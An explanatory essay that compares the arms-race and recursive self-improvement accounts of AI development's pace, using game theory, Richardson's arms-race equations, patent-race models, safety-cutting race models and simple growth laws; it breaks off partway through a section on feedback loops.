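# Is AI development an arms race or a self-reinforcing runaway process?

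## What "arms race" and "escape velocity" mean

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) explain the speed of its development in two ways. The first is an arms race, in which the companies and countries that build the most capable systems hurry because each fears that another will get there first. The second is a runaway process, in which AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems, so each advance helps produce the next whether or not anyone is racing. People often confuse the two explanations, and the phrase "escape velocity" adds to the confusion because it can mean either progress that sustains itself or a lead that nobody can close.

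The difference matters most to anyone who wants AI development to go slower. An agreement among rivals can slow it if rivalry drives the speed. But if AI's contribution to its own research drives the speed, ending the rivalry may not be enough, because a single developer with no competitors could still be accelerating. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked that the world have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* pointed out that a cynic might wonder what market leader would not want its competitors to stop catching up. That suspicion makes sense if the whole matter is a competition for first place, but it mostly does not address the worry about how much Claude speeds up Anthropic's own research. By September several heads of AI companies had joined a call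 to slow down, according to Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). News coverage tended to describe AI development as a race, as in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The racing account comes from military history. Britain and Germany built battleships against each other from 1897 to 1914, the United States and the Soviet Union did the same with nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described the general pattern in equations. The runaway account goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) connects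 this passage to today's debate. An arms race can happen without self-improving technology, as the naval race did, and Good's argument would apply even if only one developer were building such machines.

Today's frontier developers, meaning the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, and they have Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek. The US government is openly in the business of racing: the title of its AI Action Plan includes the words "Winning the Race", as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches capable people at most mental work.)

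### Rivalry and growth are separate questions

An arms race is a competition in which each side works harder because the other does, so both do more than either would alone. Whether an AI developer is in one therefore depends on whether it would go slower without rivals. Its speed alone doesn't settle this, because a company might hurry to start earning money from a better model, or because its founders expect the model to cure diseases, and it would then hurry without rivals too. It helps to separate the contest, meaning the reward for arriving before rivals, from the value of arriving at all. A patent is nearly all contest, since the second inventor gets nothing, while a treatment for one's own illness involves no contest, since it is worth the same even if someone else is treated first.

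Talk of racing does not settle the question either. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) grants that the companies say they are racing and are plainly going fast, but she argues that this is not clearly an arms race, because it is not clear that going fast is good for them, even selfishly. She compares them to chess champions who are playing aggressively but may not be in a tournament. Her use of the term is stricter than the definition above, which still counts it as an arms race when two developers each speed up because of the other and both are mistaken about what they stand to gain. Under that definition, her point is about whether the racers are making a mistake, which matters a lot for whether anyone can talk them out of racing.

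The term "arms race" is also ambiguous about whether there is a finish line. An entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, defines an AI arms race as several parties trying to be first to develop machine intelligence. The naval race, by contrast, was an open-ended build-up in which each side kept responding to the other. A reader who commented under *AI as a Trojan horse race* thought the open-ended description fits AI better, unless self-improvement turns out to be very powerful. That seems right as far as it goes, because whether there is a finish line depends partly on how progress grows.

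The growth question is whether progress in AI speeds itself up. The usual term for this is recursive self-improvement, but people use it inconsistently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses it much more broadly, to include cases where the intelligence of successive systems explodes, where progress merely gets faster by some multiple, and where the gains soon fizzle out. The broad sense is more convenient. In this sense, recursive self-improvement happens whenever AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems.

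In that sense it is already familiar. The computer scientist John Thickstun told the Los Angeles Times that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Other technologies have also contributed to their own production. In *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay written in a personal capacity, Dean Ball of OpenAI calls it "weak recursion" when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. Ball contrasts this with "strong recursion", where a technology plans and carries out its successor's development on its own, which he thinks has never happened. Smiths have used iron to make iron for some three thousand years without runaway growth in iron production, so we can infer very little about growth from the existence of a feedback loop alone.

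What would answer it is a fact about the strength of the loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the disputed term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration instead: progress whose growth rate keeps rising although outside inputs (people, chips, money) stay fixed. The relevant number is the feedback strength, the percentage by which the rate of new improvements rises when the stock of past improvements rises by one percent. Suppose the stock doubles:

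- With a feedback strength of one half, new improvements arrive about 1.4 times as fast. The stock is now twice as large, so its percentage growth has fallen by about 30%.
- With a feedback strength of exactly one, new improvements arrive twice as fast and percentage growth stays where it was. This is ordinary exponential growth.
- With a feedback strength of two, new improvements arrive four times as fast and percentage growth doubles.

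Only a strength above one gives self-sustaining acceleration. This rules out some things that people might loosely call a runaway. A technology that keeps doubling every year does not qualify, and neither does one whose doubling time shrinks only because companies keep buying more chips. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for a still stricter case, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Most other writers use the term for any very rapid, self-driven rise.

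The strategic question and the growth question are independent, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Progress does not speed itself up | Progress speeds itself up |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals drive the pace** | Britain and Germany before 1914: each orders battleships in answer to the other, but battleships do not design better battleships. | Two AI companies each rush because the other is close behind, and each new model shortens the work on the next by more than the last one did. |
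| **Rivals do not drive the pace** | A company with no close competitor improves its model with a fixed staff and fixed computers, and each gain is harder to find than the one before. | The same lone company hands the research to its model, and each version finds the next gain sooner than the last. |

In the top left, an agreement between rivals could be most of what is needed to slow development. In the bottom right, there are no rivals to agree with, so only the developer's own decision or a law could slow it. In the top right, an agreement would remove the pressure from rivals but leave the feedback. Both pressures are also matters of degree. A developer might owe a third of its haste to its rivals, and the feedback might be real but well below one, in which case neither "race" nor "runaway" would be an adequate description.

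### Escape velocity

In physics, escape velocity is the minimum speed at which an object moving away from a planet will never fall back, even with no further thrust. At the Earth's surface it is about 11.2 kilometres per second, ignoring air resistance.

Applied to AI, the engine can stand for outside inputs. Progress reaches escape velocity when its acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning it would continue even if nobody added researchers, chips or money. The image is a little misleading, because gravity keeps slowing a coasting spacecraft, whereas the claim about AI is that progress would speed up. A nuclear chain reaction is a closer fit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses this comparison and defines a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It exceeds one when a small gain in AI's research ability leads to enough further research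 productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of making progress. On this view, self-amplification begins at a stability threshold rather than at a particular level of intelligence, so a fairly unimpressive system could cross it and a brilliant one could fail to.

"Escape velocity" can also describe one competitor's lead over the others. A developer reaches it when it has an uncatchable lead, one that grows faster than followers can close it by copying and hiring. The extreme version is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that some writers think the first country or group to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could take over the world, and that this possibility could set off an arms race.

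Self-sustaining acceleration does not necessarily give a developer an uncatchable lead. In *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, Parker Whitfill, an economist at the AI evaluation organisation METR, complains that people treat an intelligence explosion as a way of winning. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, for instance, argues that it could enshrine the American lead over China. Whitfill does not find this obvious, and he is right that it needs further argument. Two developers could both sustain their own acceleration and remain level with each other. The leader's advances could also raise a follower's capability or research speed, so that the follower accelerates too. And a company could build an uncatchable lead without any self-improvement, by buying most of the world's chips and continuing to do so. The distinction matters to governments as well. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025)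 disputes the premise behind giving up AI regulation for speed, that an early advantage turns into a lasting geopolitical edge.

"Escape velocity" is not a standard technical term in AI research and is rarely used formally. One exception is *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025), which defines it for self-improvement. Chojecki aims to prove that an agent at the "baby AGI" level of his scale must eventually become superintelligent if it improves fast enough and certain other conditions hold. This claim concerns self-sustained progress, not whether one developer's agent outruns another's. Writers describing an uncatchable lead more often call it a lasting edge or a decisive strategic advantage.

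### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Arguments about whether rivals could agree to slow down usually rest on one of two simple games. In both, two developers choose separately between going slow and going fast. Going slow, or pacing, means deliberately developing more slowly than one could, and it includes pausing. Each cell below gives developer A's payoff, then developer B's, and higher is better.

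The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects. Each gains by informing on the other, but both would do better if both kept quiet.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B goes slow, A gets 4 from going fast and 3 from going slow. If B goes fast, A gets 2 from going fast and 1 from going slow. So A should go fast whatever B does, and the same goes for B. They end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. Trust does not help, because a developer that is completely certain of its rival's restraint still gains by breaking the deal. The parties have to change the payoffs. A certain penalty of more than one point for going fast would do it in this table, since going slow would then pay better in both columns, but somebody has to be able to detect the speeding and impose the penalty.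 (Repeated play can do some of the same work, if each side can punish cheating in later rounds.)

In the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare goes home with nothing.

| Stag hunt | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
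| **A goes fast** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that the 3s and 4s have changed places, but the prospects for slowing down are very different. A now does best by going slow if B goes slow, and still does best by going fast if B goes fast. Both going slow and both going fast are therefore stable outcomes, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects of the other. Let *p* be A's probability that B will go slow, and treat the payoffs as amounts. Going slow is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to A, and going fast is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so going slow is better when *p* is above one half. The same calculation in the prisoner's dilemma gives 1 + 2*p* for slow and 2 + 2*p* for fast, so going fast is better by one point at every value of *p*. In a stag hunt, then, inspections that only let each side see what the other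 is doing can be enough, and an agreement holds without penalties as long as each side expects the other to keep it.

People who write about AI disagree over which table applies. Abraham, Kavner and Moon titled their report for the research organisation RAND *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, after the pessimistic game. The essay *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* accepts that a nuclear arms race is a prisoner's dilemma but denies that the same is true of AI. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the race to superintelligence between states is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. Katja Grace's 2023 essay in TIME compares the AI race to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where anyone who sprints may break the ice under everybody. She adds that real players, unlike those in the textbook, can talk to each other,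 make commitments and check on them.

The disagreement is largely about whether a developer would rather go fast while its rival goes slow or have both go slow. Someone who expects the winner to gain an uncatchable lead and keep control of what it has built will rank going fast alone first, and see a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who expects the winner to lose control of its own system will rank it below both going slow, and see a stag hunt. Neither table covers a developer that accelerates with no rival.

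## The case that AI development is an arms race

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take the exchange to suggest that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same. If both men meant what they said, their companies are in an arms race in the strict sense, since each goes faster than it would if the other slowed. But they may not have meant it, since a speaker can safely promise a pause on a condition he doesn't expect anyone to meet.

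People who hold the arms-race view think that developers rush because they fear losing, and that they gain speed by cutting safety work. A developer can't easily get ahead by hiring better researchers, because its rivals want the same ones, but it can test a new model for two weeks instead of two months. Its rival then has a reason to shorten its own tests, and this can continue without either company being reckless or hostile. *Against racing to AGI*, which opposes racing, also treats a willingness to give up some safety for a competitive advantage as part of racing.

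*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race however large the potential catastrophe is, provided that the winner gains a sizeable advantage and everyone shares the catastrophe. Suppose the first system of some kind has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, whoever builds it, and one developer is sure that its rival will go ahead. If that developer holds back, it still faces the 10% risk and also loses the prize. Making the disaster ten times worse doesn't change its choice, because the disaster would harm it equally whoever built the system. The argument fails if the rival would stop too, or if the more careful developer would build a safer system.

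### Richardson's equations

Richardson, a Quaker, began to write equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War, as Smith recounts in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020). His arms race model has two of them:

*dx/dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

*dy/dt* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the arms of two countries, and *dx/dt* and *dy/dt* are the rates at which they grow. The constants *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country builds in reaction to the other's arms. The constants *a* and *b* measure how strongly the burden of its own arms, which Richardson called fatigue, holds it back. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances that don't depend on the other side's arms. For AI, *x* and *y* could be what two companies spend on development, and *g* and *h* could be each company's reasons to build that don't depend on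 the other's spending.

If the second country adds one unit of arms, the first eventually adds *k/a* units, the point at which its fatigue balances its reaction. The second country then adds *l/b* units for each of those, so after one full round the original unit has produced *kl/ab* more. The race is stable when *ab* exceeds *kl*, because this ratio is then below one, so each round is smaller than the last and the build-up levels off. If the ratio is above one, each round is larger.

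The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* give the formal derivation. Let *X* and *Y* be the distances of *x* and *y* from their balance point. The constants then drop out, leaving *dX/dt* = *kY* − *aX* and *dY/dt* = *lX* − *bY*. The solutions grow or shrink at rates λ that satisfy λ² + (*a* + *b*)λ + (*ab* − *kl*) = 0. Both roots are real, with sum −(*a* + *b*) and product *ab* − *kl*. When *ab* is greater than *kl*, both roots are negative and every disturbance dies away. When *ab* is less than *kl*, one root is positive and the disturbance grows.

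Suppose *a* = *b* = 1 and *g* = *h* = 1, with mild reactions of *k* = *l* = 0.5. Then *ab* is 1 and *kl* is 0.25, so the race is stable and both sides settle at 2. Either side would settle at 1 without a rival, so rivalry accounts for half of what each spends. If the reactions rise to *k* = *l* = 1.2, *kl* is 1.44, which exceeds *ab*, and there is no stable resting point. Two sides that start from zero each reach about 32 after ten units of time and about 268 after twenty, and their spending keeps growing.

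An arms race can therefore run away through mutual reaction alone, even if technology never improves. This is not self-sustaining acceleration, because the growth rate in this example falls towards a steady 20% per unit of time. More importantly, the runaway is in spending, which is one of the outside inputs. If both sides froze their budgets, Richardson's runaway would stop at once, but one driven by AI's contribution to research might not.

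The equations also show that a race doesn't require ill will. If the reactions stay strong but *g* and *h* are −1, meaning both sides would rather disarm, they disarm if each starts with less than 5 units but race without limit if each starts with more. Richardson thought that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness. Similarly, two AI companies that would both prefer a slower pace could push each other to go faster just because both are already spending a lot.

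Whether an arms race runs away also depends on what each side reacts to. Richardson considered a version of his model in which a country responds only to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, and that version always settles down. He rejected it as inadequate, because arms races do occur. But it isn't obvious which version fits AI companies. Rivalry by itself can produce a runaway if they try to outdo whatever their rivals have, as Britain did when it wanted a fleet as large as the next two combined, but not if they speed up only when they are behind.

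Richardson tested his equations on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from a total of £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He plotted each year's increase against the total, and the four points lay very close to a straight line with a slope of 0.73 per year, which implies an unstable race. But as Smith points out, exponential growth could equally come from processes inside each country, such as a military-industrial complex, with no reaction to anyone. Later tests found only limited evidence for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to follow them from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Rising AI budgets don't prove a race either, because they too could come from internal processes.

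### Patent races

Richardson said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Economists who model patent races assume that firms do think, and their results are less one-sided.

The winner of a patent race takes nearly everything, so finishing a day late can be almost as bad as never finishing. Loury in 1979 and Dasgupta and Stiglitz in 1980 built early models in which a firm's chance of making the discovery depends on its current spending. Dasgupta and Stiglitz concluded that competition can make research too fast. But in models of this kind, past work doesn't improve a firm's chances, so no firm can get ahead. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues objected that such a contest isn't really a race and studied what happens when experience accumulates.

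A tiny head start can then be enough to make a rival give up immediately, which economists call pre-emption. Suppose that research pays if one firm does it alone, but that both firms lose money if both continue until the discovery. The firm with the head start will be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a rival. After that it will never quit, so the other firm will have to. The other firm can foresee this, so it drops out at the start to save itself the expense.

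This result depends on the leader being able to stay ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues also studied a two-stage race in which a firm that is behind might still make the preliminary discovery first and take the lead. The follower may keep competing when this "leapfrogging" is possible. Secrecy has a similar effect. If firms learn of each other's efforts only after a delay, the follower can catch up before the leader responds, but as the delay approaches zero, the race returns to pre-emption. Firms that are nearly level compete hard until one gets far enough ahead that the others give up.

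In other models, too, rivals work hardest when they are close. In Harris and Vickers (1987), *Racing with Uncertainty*, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987) found the same in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, where both firms step up their efforts if the follower catches up. This seems to fit the arms-race view well, provided AI developers can overtake one another.

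Some models of competition fit the arms-race view badly. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) finds that the winner often behaves exactly as if it were the only player, so a winner-take-all prize alone does not show that rivalry is setting the pace. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) finds one equilibrium in which two firms facing uncertain returns both invest later than a single firm would, and another in which competition reduces the value of waiting.

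Laboratory tests are mixed too. *Racing with uncertainty* tested the 1987 model of Harris and Vickers and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and effort mostly did not vary with the gap as the theory predicts. In another experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tied players made the most effort, leaders came next and followers made the least. Both experiments used small artificial races, so neither can establish how a company with billions of dollars behaves, but the finding that tied players try hardest has at least some support.

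### Cutting safety to win

Unlike these models, the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes a decision about safety. Most of the later literature starts from this model, in which several teams compete to build the first true AI.

- Each team has a capability *c*, which is a random number between zero and a maximum μ. If μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
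- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's precautions matter.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

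Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ. A team's safety level is its chance of success if it wins, so winning is worth just under *s* − Δ to the runner-up. If the leader wins instead, it succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore gains by cutting safety to overtake if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore keep its safety level at or below Δ/*e*, unless its lead is at least as large as the enmity, in which case it can be completely safe.

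With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and there is a 60% chance of disaster. The runner-up could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to it, so it has no reason to undercut. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety of just under 0.4. Conceding would be worth only 0.3, so the runner-up would overtake. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

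The number of teams and what they know also affect the danger. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when the enmity is 1 and capabilities range up to 2:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows every capability | 42% | 67% |

With more teams, the leader is more likely to have a close rival. When every team's capability is public, the best team's average lead falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five, and a leader with a smaller lead can maintain less safety and still win. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, more teams reduce safety for a different reason. Cutting safety makes a team worse off only in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those cases fall from one in two with two teams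 to one in five with five, so each team loses less by cutting safety.

Knowledge of each other's progress is dangerous when rivals are close. In this example, two teams without that knowledge have no reason to cut safety, because the small gain in their chance of winning would only just match the added risk. Once they know they are nearly level, the same cut in safety could decide the race.

Both results have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. In that case, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3% when enmity is 0.5 and capabilities go up to 5. When enmity is low and skill matters little, public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge.

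Observing rivals makes the race in *Racing to the Precipice* more dangerous, whereas it ends a patent race. Staying in a patent race costs money, so a follower with no hope of winning quits. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that staying in is free, so the runner-up remains a threat until the end. AI developers spend enormous sums to stay in, so this assumption probably exaggerates how long a distant follower would persist.

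*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also simplifies by having a disaster bring every firm's payoff to zero, so that it hurts all of them equally. Teams also choose only once, at the start, and Fudenberg and Koh note that questions of observation and coordination over time therefore never arise. The model does show that sensible teams can choose to run a very large risk even when all of them understand it. Armstrong and colleagues were not trying to estimate the actual danger, so the percentages in the table shouldn't be read as estimates of it.

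### When reckless developers spread

Developers might copy whatever seems to work instead of calculating their best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 developers that meet in races and tend to imitate the more successful ones. A race takes *W* rounds. Developers earn a small income each round, and the first to finish wins a big prize. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip them and move at a higher speed *s* (a different quantity from the safety level above), but a developer that always plays unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out all its gains. In each round, an inspector or the public may also catch an unsafe developer, which then earns nothing for that round.

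When the prize is near and large, a developer's expected payoff depends almost entirely on speed, and the small incomes hardly matter. The table shows this payoff per round when unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and have a 60% chance of a setback. Payoffs are given as multiples of what a developer would get if it and its rival were both safe.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
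|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Two safe developers share a prize worth 2 and get 1 each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize, gets it 1.5 times as fast, and keeps it 40% of the time, so its payoff is 2 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.2. Two unsafe developers share the prize and get 0.6 each. These payoffs make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

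Payoffs like these give two thresholds for *p*. When *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, developers are better off if all of them are safe, because 1 is then greater than *s*(1 − *p*). Safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when it does better on average against an even mix of rivals, which requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* at 1.5, the thresholds are about 33% and 78%.

Han and colleagues call the range between 33% and 78% risk the dilemma zone. Unsafe development spreads there even though it leaves everyone worse off, so regulation helps. Above 78%, the risk is enough to make developers choose safety, and regulation changes nothing. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads but also gives the best collective outcome, so enforcing safety does harm. More competitors enlarge the dilemma zone, because one unsafe developer in the group is enough to beat the safe ones.

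Part of the dilemma zone is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. At a setback risk of 75%, for example, the race is a stag hunt because an unsafe developer gets a payoff of only 0.75 against a safe one. Unsafe development still spreads there, because unsafe developers do better on average when half of their rivals are unsafe, but reassurance that their rivals will be safe might be enough to keep developers safe.

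The advice changes when the prize is far off, because steady income then matters more than winning. Safe developers and those that copy their rival's last move become the norm. If setbacks are unlikely, the model's developers can even be too careful, and less monitoring would raise their average benefit. Han and colleagues also tried versions in which the racers share the setback, and the thresholds for a near prize did not change. But the average leaves out bystanders, who gain nothing from the race and could die in the disaster. If AI development endangers them, regulation does harm under fewer conditions than the model implies, and there might be none in which it does.

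### Where the case is weakest

All of these models fix how the technology grows before the race begins. In *Racing to the Precipice*, capability is a single number that never changes. In *To regulate or not*, the race has a set number of rounds and each developer has a set speed. Fudenberg and Koh let every firm advance at the same constant speed until it stops. All of the models assume that a better AI system doesn't make the next one easier to build, so we can't use them to determine whether feedback or rivalry is responsible for the pace.

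This could matter even to the parts of the models that concern rivalry. Richardson's fatigue terms, *a* and *b*, are constants, but they might fall if AI made further research much cheaper. In the stable example above, a drop from 1 to 0.4 would bring *ab* below *kl*, and a race that had settled down would start to run away. But under Armstrong's rule, a leader whose lead kept growing could take more and more safety precautions.

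The arms race argument also depends on the assumption that unsafe work is faster. If a team's score were *c* + *s* instead of *c* − *s*, precautions would help it win, and every team would choose complete safety. A commenter in LessWrong's *ai arms race* discussion suggested that developers may have to make their systems safe in some respects to be effective in the real world. This is partly right, since customers don't want a model that ignores instructions or deletes their files. But it probably doesn't apply to testing for rare catastrophes or holding back a finished model for three months, because those take time and the customer may never notice the difference. Han and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their model, in which detected unsafe behaviour never lengthens the race. In reality, a public disaster could delay everyone by reducing trust in AI.

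Developers without rivals would not necessarily be careful. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can each keep developing or stop. Each advance raises both profits and the hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. A firm gains from continuing as long as the percentage increase in its profits is greater than the hazard. Suppose the hazard is 2% a month, and another month of progress would raise profits by 1% for a firm with no competitor but by 3% for a firm with an equal rival, because it would also be defending its market share. The firm without a competitor would stop, while the one with a rival might continue. Rivalry adds to the danger in this example, but the firm without a competitor would still have continued through all the earlier months in which the hazard was below its own gain.

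Fudenberg and Koh prove that two competing firms always take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. They also prove an upper limit for firms that see each other's decisions immediately, and in several of their examples that limit is only slightly further than a monopolist would go. Those examples count against the view that rivalry explains nearly all of the danger, although firms that can't observe each other as well may go much further.

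### What the view predicts

The arms-race view makes several predictions about how developers respond to one another, and these test it better than their speed does:

- A developer that learns its closest rival is further behind than it thought should slow down or spend longer on testing. If it carries on exactly as before, fear of that rival was not what was driving it.
- Effort should be highest, and safety work thinnest, when the leading developers are nearly level. Safety should recover once one of them has a comfortable lead.
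- Cuts should fall mainly on precautions that delay a release. Safety work that also makes a product more attractive should survive, or even grow.
- New serious competitors should make developers less careful, and mergers should make them more careful, at least when everyone has a fair idea of how strong the others are.
- An enforceable limit on everyone should slow development substantially, and developers should accept terms that they would refuse to adopt alone.
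- If a developer's rivals stop and its own staff, chips and money stay fixed, its progress should not keep accelerating. If it does, the arms-race view can't explain the acceleration, however fiercely the companies were competing before.

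## The case that AI development is a runaway process

Good's argument of 1965 has no competitors in it. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he pointed out, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design a better one, and so on until human intelligence was "left far behind". Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wanted this to happen soon, and began with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. (Writers date the paper to either 1965 or 1966.)

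Good's argument ignores diminishing returns. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, which designs one that is 2.5% better, and so on. Every machine designs a better machine, as Good said, yet none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion follows only if the improvements don't shrink like this, and in many fields they do. Cunningham and colleagues point to industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where the feedback strength is well below one and steady progress takes ever more research effort. Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", starts from Good's paragraph and describes the process as "cognitive reinvestment". That description is better because someone who reinvests everything they earn can still have falling returns.

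Proponents of the modern runaway view think those returns will be high enough that, once AI does enough of the work of AI research, each round of progress will bring the next one sooner. A developer's progress would then accelerate even if it had no rivals and added no staff or chips.

### One growth law, three outcomes

The simplest model of this is a single equation:

*dA/dt* = *A*^*E*

Here *A* is the stock of past improvements, *t* is time in years, and *dA/dt* is the rate at which new improvements arrive. The exponent *E* is the feedback strength, because raising *A* by one percent raises *A*^*E* by about *E* percent. If *A* starts at 1, the solutions are:

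- For *E* = 0.5, *A* = (1 + *t*/2)². Progress never stops, but its growth rate falls from 100% a year at the start to 50% a year after two years.
- For *E* = 1, *A* = *e*^*t*. This is exponential growth, at 100% a year throughout.
- For *E* = 1.5, *A* = (1 − *t*/2)⁻². The bracket shrinks to zero at *t* = 2, so *A* becomes infinite after two years.

| Years | *E* = 0.5 | *E* = 1 | *E* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
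| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | – |

A quantity can become infinite in two years if its doubling times shrink fast enough. With *E* = 1.5, the first doubling takes about seven months, the second five, the third three and a half, and each later one is 29% shorter than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. With *E* = 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. The three cases are nearly identical for the first few months, so someone watching the early data would struggle to tell a runaway from a process that was about to fade.

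If *E* is below one in farming and chipmaking, we need a reason to expect AI research to be different. The usual reason is that AI systems can serve as researchers. In the economist Charles Jones's model of research, which Toby Ord uses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, *dA/dt* is proportional to *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β), where *L* is the number of researchers. λ measures how much additional researchers contribute when others are already at work, and equals 1 if they never duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

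If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, then *E* is 1 − β = 0.5 with a fixed human staff, and progress fades. Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and *A* is the efficiency with which those chips do research. Doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*, and *E* becomes 1 + λ − β = 1.5. *E* is higher only because the research staff now grows with the results of its own research. Ideas still get harder to find at the same rate, and the numbers of chips and competitors haven't changed.

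This is the most persuasive argument for the runaway view, but it assumes that AI has already replaced every human researcher. Ord points out that its model also adds more AI researchers without making any of them cleverer. He thinks the model may therefore be an underestimate, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### Two loops and their sum

Cunningham and colleagues model the period when people and AI do research together. Their *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model of a given capability. By one measure they give, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700 from its release in 2019 to 2026.

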